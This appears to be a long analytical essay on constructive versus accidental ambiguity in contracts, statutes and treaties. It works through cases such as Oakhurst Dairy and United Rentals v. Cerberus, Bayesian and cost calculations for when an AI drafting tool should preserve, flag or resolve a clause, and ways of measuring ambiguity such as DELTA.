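The negotiating or legislative record can provide more direct evidence of intent. Eban told the Security Council on the day of the vote that the delegations had deliberately left out certain words. Statements made before a dispute starts generally deserve more weight than memoirs, whose writers have reputations to protect. Kissinger and Sadat, for example, gave conflicting accounts. But a delegate who announces that a clause has only one meaning may be trying to create evidence for later, and the most candid discussions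 may have left no minutes.

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2023) argues that models can help courts by estimating how much each piece of outside evidence should count. This could help with sorting through a long negotiating file. But the method aims to predict what the parties would have said they meant, and a model that looks only for the most likely meaning will find one, so for a negotiated clause the possible answers must include that the parties agreed to leave its meaning open.

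A tool should also consider whether each party had a reason to accept the ambiguity, as Jordan and Israel did with "rightful allocation" and the parties in Rainy Sky apparently did not. Motive is probably the easiest evidence for a language model to get wrong, because the model can invent a plausible reason for almost any clause. A motive should count for more when the file contains evidence of it, such as a record that a cabinet had rejected a clearer version.

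### The missing comma in Oakhurst

A Maine overtime law shows how difficult an apparent error can be. The state required employers to pay extra for more than 40 hours' work a week, but exempted:

"The canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution of"

agricultural produce, meat and fish products, and perishable foods. Drivers for Oakhurst Dairy delivered perishable food but did not pack it. If "distribution" was a separate item in the list, they had no right to overtime. If the law exempted only packing, whether for shipment or for distribution, they did. A comma after "shipment" would have settled the matter in the dairy's favour.

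In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, the trial court thought the law clearly exempted distribution. The appeal court disagreed, and its opinion (Barron, 2017) covers much of the evidence a drafting tool would need to consider.

| Evidence | For the dairy | For the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| The words | "Shipment" and "distribution" mean the same thing, so packing for both would be redundant | Shipment uses an outside carrier, while distribution uses the seller's own drivers |
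| The grammar | "Or" normally comes before the last item in a list, and there is none before "packing" | Every undisputed activity ends in "-ing", but "distribution" does not |
| Maine's drafting manual | It tells drafters to leave out the comma before the last item | It tells them to be careful when an item has a modifier, as "packing" does |
| A related 1961 law | It excluded workers engaged in "distributing" certain products | The legislature dropped that clear wording when it wrote the exemption |

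Given the drafting manual, the missing comma is much weaker evidence of a mistake than it would be elsewhere. Maine's drafters normally leave it out, but a tool that applied only ordinary American punctuation rules might treat the omission as an error. The older law is harder to assess because the legislature may have changed its wording to narrow the exemption, or may have rewritten it carelessly.

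Barron found none of this decisive. Maine's courts read ambiguous wage laws to further the laws' purpose of protecting workers, so the drivers won. Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy’s $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018) reports that the dairy then agreed to pay 127 drivers $5 million. If an AI tool had added the comma during a routine clean-up of the statute, the dairy would have won.

In 2017, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Update the Statutes Governing the Bureau of Labor Standards* rewrote the list, separating the activities with semicolons and changing "distribution" to "distributing", which makes it an exempt activity in its own right. The change applies back to 1995, but not to cases that were pending on 12 March 2017, the day before the appeal court's decision. The rewrite shows what legislators wanted in 2017, but it is poor evidence of what their predecessors meant when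 they wrote the exemption in 1965.

Both sides argued that the law had one meaning, and nothing in the opinion suggests that rival groups of legislators agreed to leave the point open. A tool could therefore conclude that the ambiguity was probably unintended and still have no basis for choosing which version to restore.

### How courts correct scrivener's errors

Lawyers call a mistake in writing down an intended text a scrivener's error. Courts will correct one, but usually only if they are sure both that there was a mistake and what the text should have been.

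The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave a clear version of this test for statutes in Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution (2000). A judge must be sure of the provision's purpose, be sure that Parliament accidentally failed to achieve it, and know the substance, though not necessarily the exact words, of what Parliament would otherwise have enacted.

American courts take a similar approach, though they can be strict. In 1993 the US Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks in a 1916 banking law because the law's structure and subject showed where they belonged. But in Lamie v. United States Trustee (2004), the Court refused to restore a few words that Congress had apparently dropped by accident from a bankruptcy law, because the remaining sentence, though ungrammatical, still had a plain meaning.

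Courts can correct an obvious mistake in a contract in much the same way. In MonSolar, the court could see that the rent formula made no commercial sense and how the parties must have meant it to work. If the mistake is not obvious from the contract, a party can ask a court to rewrite the document to match what the parties had agreed. American courts generally require clear and convincing evidence for this, which is a higher standard than they apply in most civil cases.

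Article 79 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a procedure for correcting a treaty's text when the states concerned agree that it contains an error. If one of them insists that the wording is what it signed, an editor cannot simply change it.

The Oakhurst exemption would fail these tests because the right correction was unclear. A drafting tool should likewise estimate the probability that a clause contains a mistake separately from the probability that a particular correction is right. "Thirty (15) days" is almost certainly a mistake, but the phrase alone does not show whether the parties agreed on 30 days or 15.

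### Combining the evidence

Bayes' theorem offers a way to combine signs that point in different directions. In this illustrative example, the numbers are invented.

A supply contract requires the Buyer to pay "within 30 days of delivery". This could mean 30 days after the goods leave the factory or 30 days after they arrive. A drafting tool finds two pieces of evidence:

- An earlier draft had the alternatives "[dispatch] [arrival]" in brackets. The parties may have chosen "delivery" because it could mean either.
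- The contract defines "Delivery", with a capital letter, as arrival at the Buyer's warehouse, and uses the capital everywhere else. The small letter in this clause may be a typing mistake.

The tool compares two explanations, that the parties left the word open on purpose and that they made an error. It starts with even odds. For each piece of evidence, it estimates how much more likely that evidence would be under one explanation than under the other, and multiplies:

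new odds of intent = old odds × (probability of the evidence if intended ÷ probability of the evidence if an error)

Suppose bracketed alternatives are eight times more likely to appear when the ambiguity is deliberate than when it is an error. If the tool starts from even odds and finds them, the odds of intent become 8 to 1, a probability of 8 ÷ (8 + 1), or 0.89. If it instead finds only the clash with the defined term, and that clash is six times more likely when the wording is an error, the odds of intent become 1 to 6, a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 6), or 0.14.

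| Evidence found | Odds of intent to error | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Bracketed alternatives only | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Clash with a defined term only | 1 to 6 | 0.14 |
| Both | 8 to 6 | 0.57 |

With both pieces of evidence the tool is almost back where it started, but for better reasons.

The starting odds matter a lot. In a routine contract built from a template, an error might be four times as likely as a deliberate compromise before the tool sees any evidence. The bracketed draft would then raise the probability of intent to only 0.67. For a ceasefire text that diplomats argued over for weeks, the starting odds should probably favour intent.

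The multiplication also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know which explanation is true. An email in the file that only describes the brackets adds almost no new evidence. Counting it as another factor of eight would raise the odds to 64 to 1, which is far too high.

Choosing the factors is the hardest part. Nobody seems to have measured how often bracketed alternatives come before deliberate compromises and how often before mistakes. A model can supply a number, but it may be little more than a guess. Researchers could get better figures by collecting clauses whose history they know and counting how often each sign appears. Until then, the calculation is mainly useful for showing which evidence matters and whether a tool has counted it twice.

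Some ambiguous wording may be neither deliberate nor an error. It can remain because a drafter ran out of time or because departments within one company each had their own reasons to accept it. A tool that must label every ambiguity as either deliberate or an error would misclassify these cases.

### When only one side knew

Suppose the Supplier's lawyer noticed the lowercase "d" in "delivery" and kept quiet, hoping to demand payment from the date of dispatch, while the Buyer's lawyer assumed the word was the defined term. This was not constructive ambiguity, because the Supplier intended the ambiguity and the Buyer did not know it existed.

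Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, the Buyer's meaning prevails if the Supplier knew what the Buyer understood and the Buyer did not know that the Supplier meant something else. The Supplier therefore cannot rely on a second reading that it kept secret, although the Buyer may have trouble proving what the Supplier knew.

The result can be different if neither side noticed the ambiguity. Hall and Paschal describe Raffles v. Wichelhaus, an English case about 125 bales of cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called Peerless. Two ships of that name were making the voyage. The seller meant the one that left in December, and the buyers meant the one that left in October. The court held that there was no contract because the parties had never agreed on the same thing. If a drafting tool had flagged the second ship before they signed,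 the parties could have specified which one they meant.

A tool should estimate separately whether each party knew that the wording was open, because a single probability of intent hides differences between them. If the probability is 90 per cent for the Supplier and 30 per cent for the Buyer, the probability that both knew is at most 30 per cent. Documents that both parties saw are therefore particularly valuable. A bracketed draft that they exchanged suggests shared knowledge, while a memo in the Supplier's own files shows only what the Supplier was thinking.

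### When the tool has only the final text

Most users will probably paste in a clause or upload a finished document without the drafting history. The tool can examine the wording, definitions and genre conventions, but it has to guess at the negotiations and the parties' motives.

In the payment example, a tool with only the final contract would put the probability that the ambiguity is deliberate at 0.14, because the clause clashes with the defined term. That estimate is correct given the evidence, but the bracketed draft would raise it to 0.57. The tool should therefore report both its estimate and which missing documents could change it. How it should handle the clause in the meantime also depends on how much harm a mistake would cause.

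A model's training data cannot include the history of a confidential draft that two governments finished this morning. It may include the dispute over "the" in Resolution 242, so famous texts can make this problem look easier than it is.

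## When a tool should preserve, ask or resolve

Once a drafting tool has estimated how likely it is that a clause is open on purpose, it still has to decide what to do. For the supply contract that requires payment "within 30 days of delivery", it has five reasonable options:

- Preserve silently. It leaves "delivery" alone and doesn't mention it.
- Preserve and flag. It leaves the word alone but tells the user that it could mean dispatch or arrival.
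- Ask. Before finishing the work, it asks which meaning the user wants, or whether to keep both.
- Offer alternatives. It shows the original next to a version with "dispatch" and one with "arrival", and explains who would benefit from each.
- Resolve and disclose. It changes the word to the defined term, "Delivery", and reports the change.

A tool could also change the word without telling anyone, but users can't reverse an edit they don't know about.

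### How much the task allows

Someone who asks for a translation or copy-edit of an agreement wants its terms to stay the same, while someone who asks for a first draft of a payment clause wants the tool to choose terms. A poor choice does less harm in a first draft because the other side will read the draft as a proposal, and people rarely read a translation that way.

| Task | Usual response to open wording | When the tool may settle the point |
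|---|---|---|
| Translation | Keep both readings | The grammar forces a choice, which the tool then discloses |
| Copy-editing | Leave the wording and flag it | The slip is obvious and has only one possible correction |
| Summarising | Explain that the text leaves the point open | The user asks which reading is likelier, and the tool presents its answer as an opinion |
| Contract review | Flag it and offer alternatives, including no change | The user accepts a proposed change |
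| Drafting from instructions | Match the precision of the instructions | The user wants the tool to propose terms, and it lists the choices it made |

Instructions can change these defaults. A lawyer who writes "turn every deadline into a number of days" has authorised the tool to replace "promptly". A request to "make this clearer" does not authorise that change.

The user may not have the authority to settle the point either. A junior official could answer a question about the 22 October clause, but only the government could concede the return. The tool should word its question so that the official can pass it on to the negotiators.

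### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Let p be the probability that the drafters meant to leave the clause open. Suppose that settling a clause they wanted open costs 10 units, because the parties have to renegotiate it or one of them loses an argument it had bargained for. Leaving a mistake in place costs 2, and a question costs 0.5 in the user's time. Then:

expected cost of resolving = p × 10

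expected cost of preserving = (1 − p) × 2

If p, the probability that the ambiguity is deliberate, is 0.3, the wording is probably a mistake, but preserving it still has a lower expected loss (1.4) than resolving it (3). Asking has the lowest expected loss of the three.

The estimate of p for the payment clause depended on which documents the tool had. The table uses the same costs for those estimates and for a reference to a section that doesn't exist.

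| Evidence | p | Resolve | Preserve | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken cross-reference | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Resolve |
| Clash with a defined term | 0.14 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Clash and a bracketed draft | 0.57 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Ask |
| Bracketed draft only | 0.89 | 8.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Preserve |

With these values, the tool should resolve when p is below 0.05, preserve when it is above 0.75 and ask in between. If nobody is available to ask, as when software processes a batch of documents overnight, it should resolve when p is below one in six and preserve otherwise.

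Different losses can reverse the answer. If the unclear sentence tells a factory worker when to cut the power before clearing a jam, leaving a mistake in place might mean a loss of 50. With p at 0.3, preserving has an expected loss of 35, against 3 for resolving, so a tool that cannot ask should choose the safer reading and disclose it. Asking too many questions can also increase the loss from each one. A user who has to answer forty will probably start clicking through, and if the loss per question is 2, preserving is better than asking.

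A question is useful only if the user can answer it. With p at 0.3, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a useful answer is above about 36 per cent. Below that, the tool will too often incur the 0.5 loss from asking and still have to preserve the clause, at an expected loss of 1.4.

The formula for resolving also assumes that the tool knows the right correction. For "within thirty (15) days", p is close to zero, so the formula gives resolving an expected loss near zero. But if the tool has an even chance of picking the wrong number, and the wrong number carries a loss of 10, the expected loss is about 5.

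Resolving an ambiguous clause is less risky when the tool discloses the change in a note. If users notice and reverse four out of five wrong resolutions, the expected harm at p = 0.3 falls from 3 to 0.6. But when users don't read the notes, preserving the clause does less harm on average than resolving it.

These figures are invented, and nobody could reliably quantify the harm of losing a ceasefire. But for negotiated texts, it is realistic to assume that wrongly resolving a deliberate ambiguity does more harm than preserving a mistake, because the parties can often correct a mistake later but may be unable to rebuild a broken compromise.

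### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should shape a model's understanding of what people want. OpenAI also wants models to follow relevant professional norms.

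Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's criticism of models that follow instructions only literally and of any model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". By his account, a model given an ambiguous request should cover the possible meanings if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's guidance for Claude (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), explains that someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want substantive changes to its content. Claude should also respect preferences that users might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity" and avoid assuming too much about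 what the user really wants.

These passages concern what a user is asking for, so applying them to a clause in the user's document is an inference, though a fairly natural one. A diplomat who asks for smoother prose surely wants the treaty to keep its possible readings, but might not think to say so. Anthropic's advice about bugs supports flagging a doubtful clause without changing it. OpenAI's warning about private decisions counts against fixing an apparent mistake without telling the user. Translators' professional norms presumably include not adding meaning, but that is also an inference.

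Some of the guidance would work badly inside a clause. A chatbot can answer each meaning of an ambiguous question in turn, but writing both meanings into a clause like the one about the Bank and "its insurer" creates a third meaning. A tool also shouldn't flag every ambiguity. Commenting on every "reasonable" in a contract would be the "hedge-everything" kind of help that Anthropic specifically does not want from Claude.

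Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its models always behave as described. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude, and add that some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. For drafting and translation tools, difficult cases include clauses that might be either compromises or mistakes.

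### The Cerberus case

The calculation above leaves out the harm that keeping a deliberate ambiguity can do, as a failed takeover worth about $7 billion shows. In June 2007, companies set up by the private equity firm Cerberus agreed to buy the equipment rental company United Rentals for $34.50 a share. In November, Cerberus pulled out, citing uncertainty in the financial markets. It offered either to pay a $100 million fee set out in the agreement or to renegotiate. United Rentals refused both and asked a Delaware court to order the buyers to complete the purchase.

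According to Duhl's *Conscious Ambiguity* (2009), one provision of the agreement gave United Rentals the right to such an order, subject to section 8.2(e). That section made the $100 million fee the only remedy if either side terminated the agreement. Lawyers from big firms on both sides had approved the text knowing that these provisions seemed to conflict.

In December 2007, the court in United Rentals v. RAM Holdings ruled against United Rentals. It applied the "forthright negotiator principle", under which a party that knows or should know how the other side interprets a contract, and says nothing, cannot later insist on its own interpretation. The buyers had understood the contract to mean that nobody could force them to complete the purchase, and the court found that United Rentals knew or should have known this. United Rentals took the fee and did not appeal.

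Given evidence of how the lawyers behaved, a tool would have set p close to 1, and the calculation would have favored preserving the wording silently. That would have been bad for United Rentals, because whoever approved the deal needed to know that the company might get only $100 million if the buyer changed its mind. A tool that works for one party should therefore usually tell its user about an important ambiguity, even when the evidence strongly suggests that the drafters left it there on purpose.

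According to an expert report from the case, which Duhl quotes, one attraction of this style of drafting is that a single "subject to" sentence can change the effect of several provisions without anyone rewriting them. The many people who have to approve the agreement then have fewer changes to read. An AI tool could rewrite all the affected provisions in seconds, but people would still have to review the changes.

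### Ambiguity that misleads

Duhl concludes that lawyers should not write ambiguous contracts on purpose. He argues that they have a professional duty to draft clearly and an ethical duty to reveal inconsistencies they know about. He also argues that courts enforce a contract because the parties agreed to it, so if the wording hides a disagreement, a court may hold one party to something it never accepted. He does not object to vague or open terms in general.

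On the other side, Duhl quotes Judge Richard Posner, who wrote that deliberate ambiguity may be necessary to make a contract at all. Parties who cannot agree on some points may be "content to take their chances on being able to resolve them" later. Duhl thinks Posner is really describing open terms. Duhl also quotes the law professor Jeffrey Lipshaw, who has the impression that lawyers nearly always let unclear wording stand for fear of wrecking the deal. Lipshaw suggests that they prefer a certain deal now, even at the risk of a lawsuit later.

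Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai expect ambiguity to be most useful in long, complex contracts between parties who depend on each other and face an uncertain market. The Cerberus agreement fits this description poorly. It was a single sale that would have left the shareholders of United Rentals with no continuing relationship with the buyer, so there was little reason to expect the two sides to work out the conflicting provisions together.

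Duhl's distinction between vague and ambiguous terms is of limited help to a drafting tool. He accepts that "best efforts" raises some of the same problems as an ambiguous term if lawyers use it to hide a disagreement between their clients. Whether one side is unaware of what the other means therefore seems to matter more than whether the term is vague or ambiguous. Jordan and Israel each knew roughly what the other wanted from "rightful allocation", so neither was deceiving the other. But a Supplier who keeps quiet about the second meaning of "delivery" is deceiving the other party.

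Ambiguous treaty wording that both negotiators understand can still mislead the people they represent. Its defenders can argue that a clear text might never win approval, while its critics can argue that voters should know what they are approving. A drafting tool cannot settle that argument, but it doesn't always have to choose a side, because it can keep the ambiguity in the treaty and still explain it to a voter who asks what the treaty requires.

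One alternative is to admit in the text that a point is undecided. In one of Duhl's examples, a farmer agrees to sell 100 acres in a year's time at a price the two sides will agree on then. Nobody is misled, but the buyer may end up with nothing to enforce. In Walker v. Keith (1964), a Kentucky court refused to enforce the renewal of a ten-year lease because the parties had never settled the rent. For sales of goods, American courts can usually set a reasonable price unless the parties intended not to be bound without one. A tool that suggests "price to be agreed" should mention the risk that the agreement can't be enforced. In diplomacy, admitting that a point is undecided may defeat the purpose, since Sadat could hardly have presented a text to Egyptians that described the return to the 22 October line as undecided.

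### Working for one side or for everyone

A tool that works for one side can report its findings to that side alone. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude acts for the person using it as a translator, not for the other speaker. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent their interests.

By the same reasoning, the Supplier's tool could tell only the Supplier about the problem with "delivery". If the Supplier then asked for an email assuring the Buyer that the 30 days run from arrival, while planning to count them from dispatch, the tool should refuse to write it. The right response is less clear if the Supplier only tells the tool to leave the word alone. The tool could reasonably comply, but it should warn the Supplier that the secret reading would probably fail in court.

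A treaty secretariat's tool serves every delegation. Flagging an ambiguity to one delegation gives it an advantage, while flagging it to all of them may reopen a compromise. Silence is therefore a better default for a shared tool than for one that serves a single party, at least where the record shows that the delegations argued over the wording. The tool can safely report a broken cross-reference to everyone. When it cannot distinguish a compromise from a mistake, it should probably alert a neutral person, such as the secretariat's legal adviser, who can discreetly find out what the delegations know.

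Two companies might also use the same tool separately. If it privately tells each of them that "delivery" is ambiguous, neither will know that the other knows. The tool must not tell either company what the other has been told, even if doing so would save them a lot of trouble.

### People who did not negotiate

The drafters' intentions deserve less weight when the people affected had no part in negotiating the text. Duhl limits his discussion to lawyers whose clients have at least as much bargaining power as the other side, and notes that consumers may have to accept ambiguous language. Shur-Ofry and Tur-Sinai exclude standard form contracts from their defence of ambiguity.

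Suppose a gym's terms allow members to cancel "on one month's notice after the first year". A member might expect to give notice in the twelfth month and leave at the end of it. The gym might argue that notice can begin only after the year has ended, which means a thirteenth payment. Even if the gym chose the wording to collect that payment, the tool should not treat losing it as a reason to keep the clause ambiguous. It should recommend a clear version and ask the gym which rule it wants.

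The gym may gain less from the ambiguity than it hopes, because courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, especially when that party had more bargaining power. A tool helping the member should explain both readings and mention this rule.

Ambiguity matters even more in criminal law. American courts can strike down offences that are too vague, and under the rule of lenity they can resolve an ambiguous offence in the defendant's favour. The drafter of a new offence therefore has good reason to want every ambiguity flagged, both to be fair to the public and to avoid failed prosecutions.

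When the offence is already law, a tool has no authority to settle its meaning. If someone asks for a plain-English version and gets only the narrower reading, they may do something the police treat as a crime. The rule of lenity might help them in court, but it would not prevent the arrest. If they get only the broader reading, they may give up something they had every right to do. The tool should explain both readings and say which conduct is risky.

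### When a flag becomes evidence

If a tool flags an ambiguity with a comment in a shared draft, the other side will see it, and a point that everyone had quietly passed over may return to the negotiations. This could also happen by accident if somebody forwards a file without removing the comments. In the 1973 ceasefire talks, a margin note reading "unclear whether Israel has to return" might have forced the two governments to discuss the one thing the wording let them avoid.

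A private chat is safer during the talks but may become evidence in a later dispute. Evidence of the negotiations was one of the three obstacles the Delaware court identified in United Rentals' case. Suppose the tool flags "delivery" and the Supplier's lawyer types, "Leave it, they think it means arrival." If the Buyer obtained that chat, it would have the proof it needed of what the Supplier knew. Whether the Buyer could obtain it would depend on the court's disclosure rules and on whether legal privilege covered the chat, which the lawyer should not assume.

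There are still reasons for a tool to point out an ambiguity. The Delaware court's test covered what United Rentals should have known as well as what it did know, so not being told is an unreliable defence. A warning would also help honest users, such as the Buyer in this example or a Supplier who hadn't noticed the second meaning. A record can protect a genuine compromise too. If the two lawyers exchange messages accepting that the date is open, it will be much harder for either company to claim later that the other deceived it.

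The tool can avoid much of the risk through the placement and wording of the flag. A message to the user outside the document is usually better than a comment in the margin. It might read, "'Delivery' could mean dispatch or arrival. The defined term means arrival. Do you want to change it?" The user can answer no without giving a reason. "Did you leave this open on purpose?" would give the tool a better estimate of intent, but the user would have to put a motive in writing to answer it. The neutral question is probably enough for most business contracts.

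Neutral wording is different from helping to hide something. A tool should not advise a user to delete a chat on the grounds that it might be damaging in a dispute. Lawyers often have a duty to keep such records once they expect a lawsuit.

Memory adds another risk, because a tool that has read a client's confidential files might reveal months later, in a comment on a shared draft, that an ambiguity is deliberate. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants its models to use information about a user without disclosing anything private. That would seem to rule out such a comment, but a model could still make one if it failed to identify the information as private.

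A law firm could also turn off all comments in shared drafts. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow a business's restrictive instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, as when an airline tells its customer service tool not to discuss the weather. Protecting a negotiation is presumably such a reason. But the firm should leave private warnings on for important terms, because otherwise its own lawyers may not realize what their client has agreed to until after the client has signed.

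## How to test whether a tool preserves ambiguity

A buyer of a drafting tool needs to know whether its edits preserve a clause's possible readings. A more promising test than comparing the wording is to ask people how each version of the clause applies to particular events, then check whether they still disagree about the same events. Neither a word-by-word comparison nor the distance measure that Abdulhai and colleagues used on student essays will show whether the readings are preserved.

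### Measuring disagreement about cases

Dong and colleagues built a measure called DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity) on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Researchers choose a set of cases, meaning events to which the text might apply, and a set of people to act as raters.
2. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the text permit this, and does the text prohibit it?
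3. A rater who answers "yes, no" gets a judgment of 1, and one who answers "no, yes" gets 0. Giving the same answer to both counts as 0.5, which usually means the rater thinks the text doesn't address the case.
4. For each case, the researchers take the mean judgment, m, and calculate disagreement as 4m(1 − m).
5. The text's score is the average over all the cases.

If everyone gives a firm answer, 2m(1 − m) is the chance that two raters picked at random will contradict each other. This can't exceed a half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0, where everyone agrees, to 1, where opinion is evenly divided.

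Suppose the factory contract requires the Supplier to report dangerous faults "promptly", and an AI tool changes this to "within three days". Raters judge whether the contract permits each of two delays. In the first, the Supplier finds a loose safety guard on Friday evening and reports it on Monday morning. In the second, the Supplier reports a cracked blade two days after finding it. The judgments here are invented.

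| Case | Mean, "promptly" | Disagreement | Mean, "within three days" | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose guard, reported after the weekend | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Cracked blade, reported after two days | 0.3 | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.92 | | 0.18 |

The edit has removed most of the disagreement, along with the Buyer's argument that two days is too long to wait before reporting a cracked blade. The few remaining doubts about the guard might come from raters who count Friday as the first day. DELTA measures only how open a text is in practice, so someone still has to decide how open it should be. If the parties had asked for a firm deadline, the same fall from 0.92 to 0.18 would be a success.

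The scores also depend on the choice of cases and raters. With two easier cases, such as a report after ten minutes and one after a year, "promptly" would have scored close to zero. A score of 0.92 therefore means nothing by itself, and researchers can compare two versions only if they use the same cases and similar raters.

### Disagreement between raters and doubt within them

A mean of 0.5 can arise in two ways. Five raters may be sure that the contract permits the weekend delay while five are sure that it doesn't, or all ten may be unable to say. DELTA separates the two. If x is one rater's judgment of a case, then:

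4m(1 − m) = average of 4x(1 − x) + 4 × variance of x

The average term measures uncertainty within each rater, and the variance term measures disagreement between raters. If five raters answer 1 and five answer 0, the average term is zero and the variance is 0.25, so all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between raters. If all ten answer 0.5, the variance is zero, so all the uncertainty is within individual raters.

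This split might help distinguish constructive ambiguity from muddled drafting, although nobody seems to have tested the idea. Negotiators choose constructive ambiguity so that each side can be fairly confident in its own reading. Raters who read the text from different sides should therefore disagree about what it means. A muddled clause should leave most individual readers unsure what it requires.

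There are probably exceptions. In the Oakhurst case, both the dairy and its drivers were sure what the overtime law meant, though the legislature probably never wanted two readings. Neutral lawyers shown the 22 October clause would probably see both readings and refuse to choose, which would make a deliberate ambiguity look like a muddle. The questions are also crude, because a rater who guesses consistently counts as certain. Researchers could ask raters how confident they are, and try the measure on clauses whose history is already known.

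### What DELTA has shown so far

Collecting human judgments is slow, so Dong and colleagues also built a version that uses language models. GPT-5 generates the cases, along with short descriptions of people with opposing interests. For each person, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a paragraph about their values and concerns, then judges the cases in that person's role.

The researchers used their 20 university speech policies to test whether simulated raters disagree about the same texts as human raters. Some policies were precise, such as a ban on true threats against specific people. Others were platitudes, such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth." Both groups applied the policies to 20 real campus controversies. Each policy had 30 human raters, split evenly among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, who were instructed to judge "like a referee applying the rules of a game".

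The two sets of rankings have a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. That is high enough to help pick out texts that deserve a closer look, but too low to decide whether a particular edit removed a particular reading. The figure also comes from a single subject on which Americans have well-known political differences, and a model may be worse at imitating the two sides of a water dispute.

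A model's direct ratings of ambiguity predicted human disagreement poorly, even when the prompt described the DELTA method and asked the model to imagine how people might disagree. The model apparently had to work through the cases to predict disagreement better.

A harder test used 20 policies modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague, but two opposing groups of simulated voters would apply them in the same way. The other ten sounded precise but contained a term that the groups understood differently. DELTA ranked the ten vague-sounding policies as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings ranked the 20 in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the groups and policies to produce this contrast, so the result shows that direct ratings can fail badly but not how often they do. However, negotiated wording such as "territories occupied in the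 recent conflict" can be just as deceptive.

Dong and colleagues then used DELTA to test a common defence of ambiguity, that it helps people with different views to support the same text. They analysed four online consultations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In each, participants split into two opposing groups in how they voted on one another's proposals. The researchers measured a proposal's broad support by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. More ambiguous proposals did not have broader support in any consultation, and they may have had slightly less in the Austrian one on energy.

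A British experiment gave a similar result. People in small groups rated statements that an AI system had written to express their common ground. The more ambiguous the statement, the fewer people strongly agreed with it, and the more were lukewarm or neutral. The proportion who disagreed hardly changed, so ambiguity seems to have reduced enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

These results are evidence against using vague language to attract the public, but they are weak evidence about treaties. None of the participants needed an opponent's signature, and nobody had bargained over the wording to give each side a reading it could defend at home. In the consultation data, there is also a translation problem. Participants voted on proposals in Chinese or German, but DELTA scored English translations by GPT-5. If the translations removed some ambiguities or added others, the researchers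 were comparing support for one text with the ambiguity of another.

### Model judges who are meant to agree

Developers sometimes train a model by having another model judge whether its answers comply with written rules. If the rules are unclear, different judges will interpret them differently and train the model toward different behavior. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement in order to get rid of it.

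The researchers took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five open models to judge whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers measured disagreement with entropy, which is similar to DELTA's formula for a yes-or-no question. When five judges split three to two, the entropy is 0.97 and the DELTA disagreement is 0.96.

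They then had a model rewrite five of the most contested rules. A judge model applied each version under twelve interpretive strategies borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly, and the system favoured versions on which the twelve results agreed. Small changes of wording greatly reduced disagreement. For the rule that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity", disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the model changed the wording to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity".

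Another rewrite made a rule easier to apply by removing a duty. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new one only forbids it to "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027. (The paper's discussion swaps the two versions, but its list of rules is clear.) A bread recipe obviously complies with the new rule, but judges could argue about whether it opposes torture, as the original required. Despite the lost duty, most of the seven people who checked the rewrites did not consider the change in meaning substantial.

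This may well be a good tradeoff for training a chatbot. He and colleagues accept that legislators can have sound reasons for ambiguity, and they warn that more consistent judgments may not match what a rule's author intended. But if developers of a drafting tool adopted their score as a target, they would train the tool to do what negotiators fear.

Rewarding disagreement instead would be no better, because the tool would learn to make every clause as contentious as possible. A tool that preserves ambiguity should keep people's judgments of each case close to what they were before the edit, whether or not people agreed about it.

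Using models as judges creates another problem. All five models tended towards broad interpretations by default, though this varied by rule. A panel of models could therefore agree on the broad reading of a treaty clause and miss the narrow one that a government had negotiated.

### Real disputes as a yardstick

Simulated disagreement may not resemble real disputes. In *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, Hall and Paschal checked their clarity grades against actual disputes on prediction markets, using a sample of 10,000 sets of rules. Three flaws stood out as predictors of disputes: a vaguely defined question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source for the result.

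From a pair of markets, one disputed and one not, their statistical model picks the disputed one about three times in four, which is equivalent to an AUC ("area under the curve") of about 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

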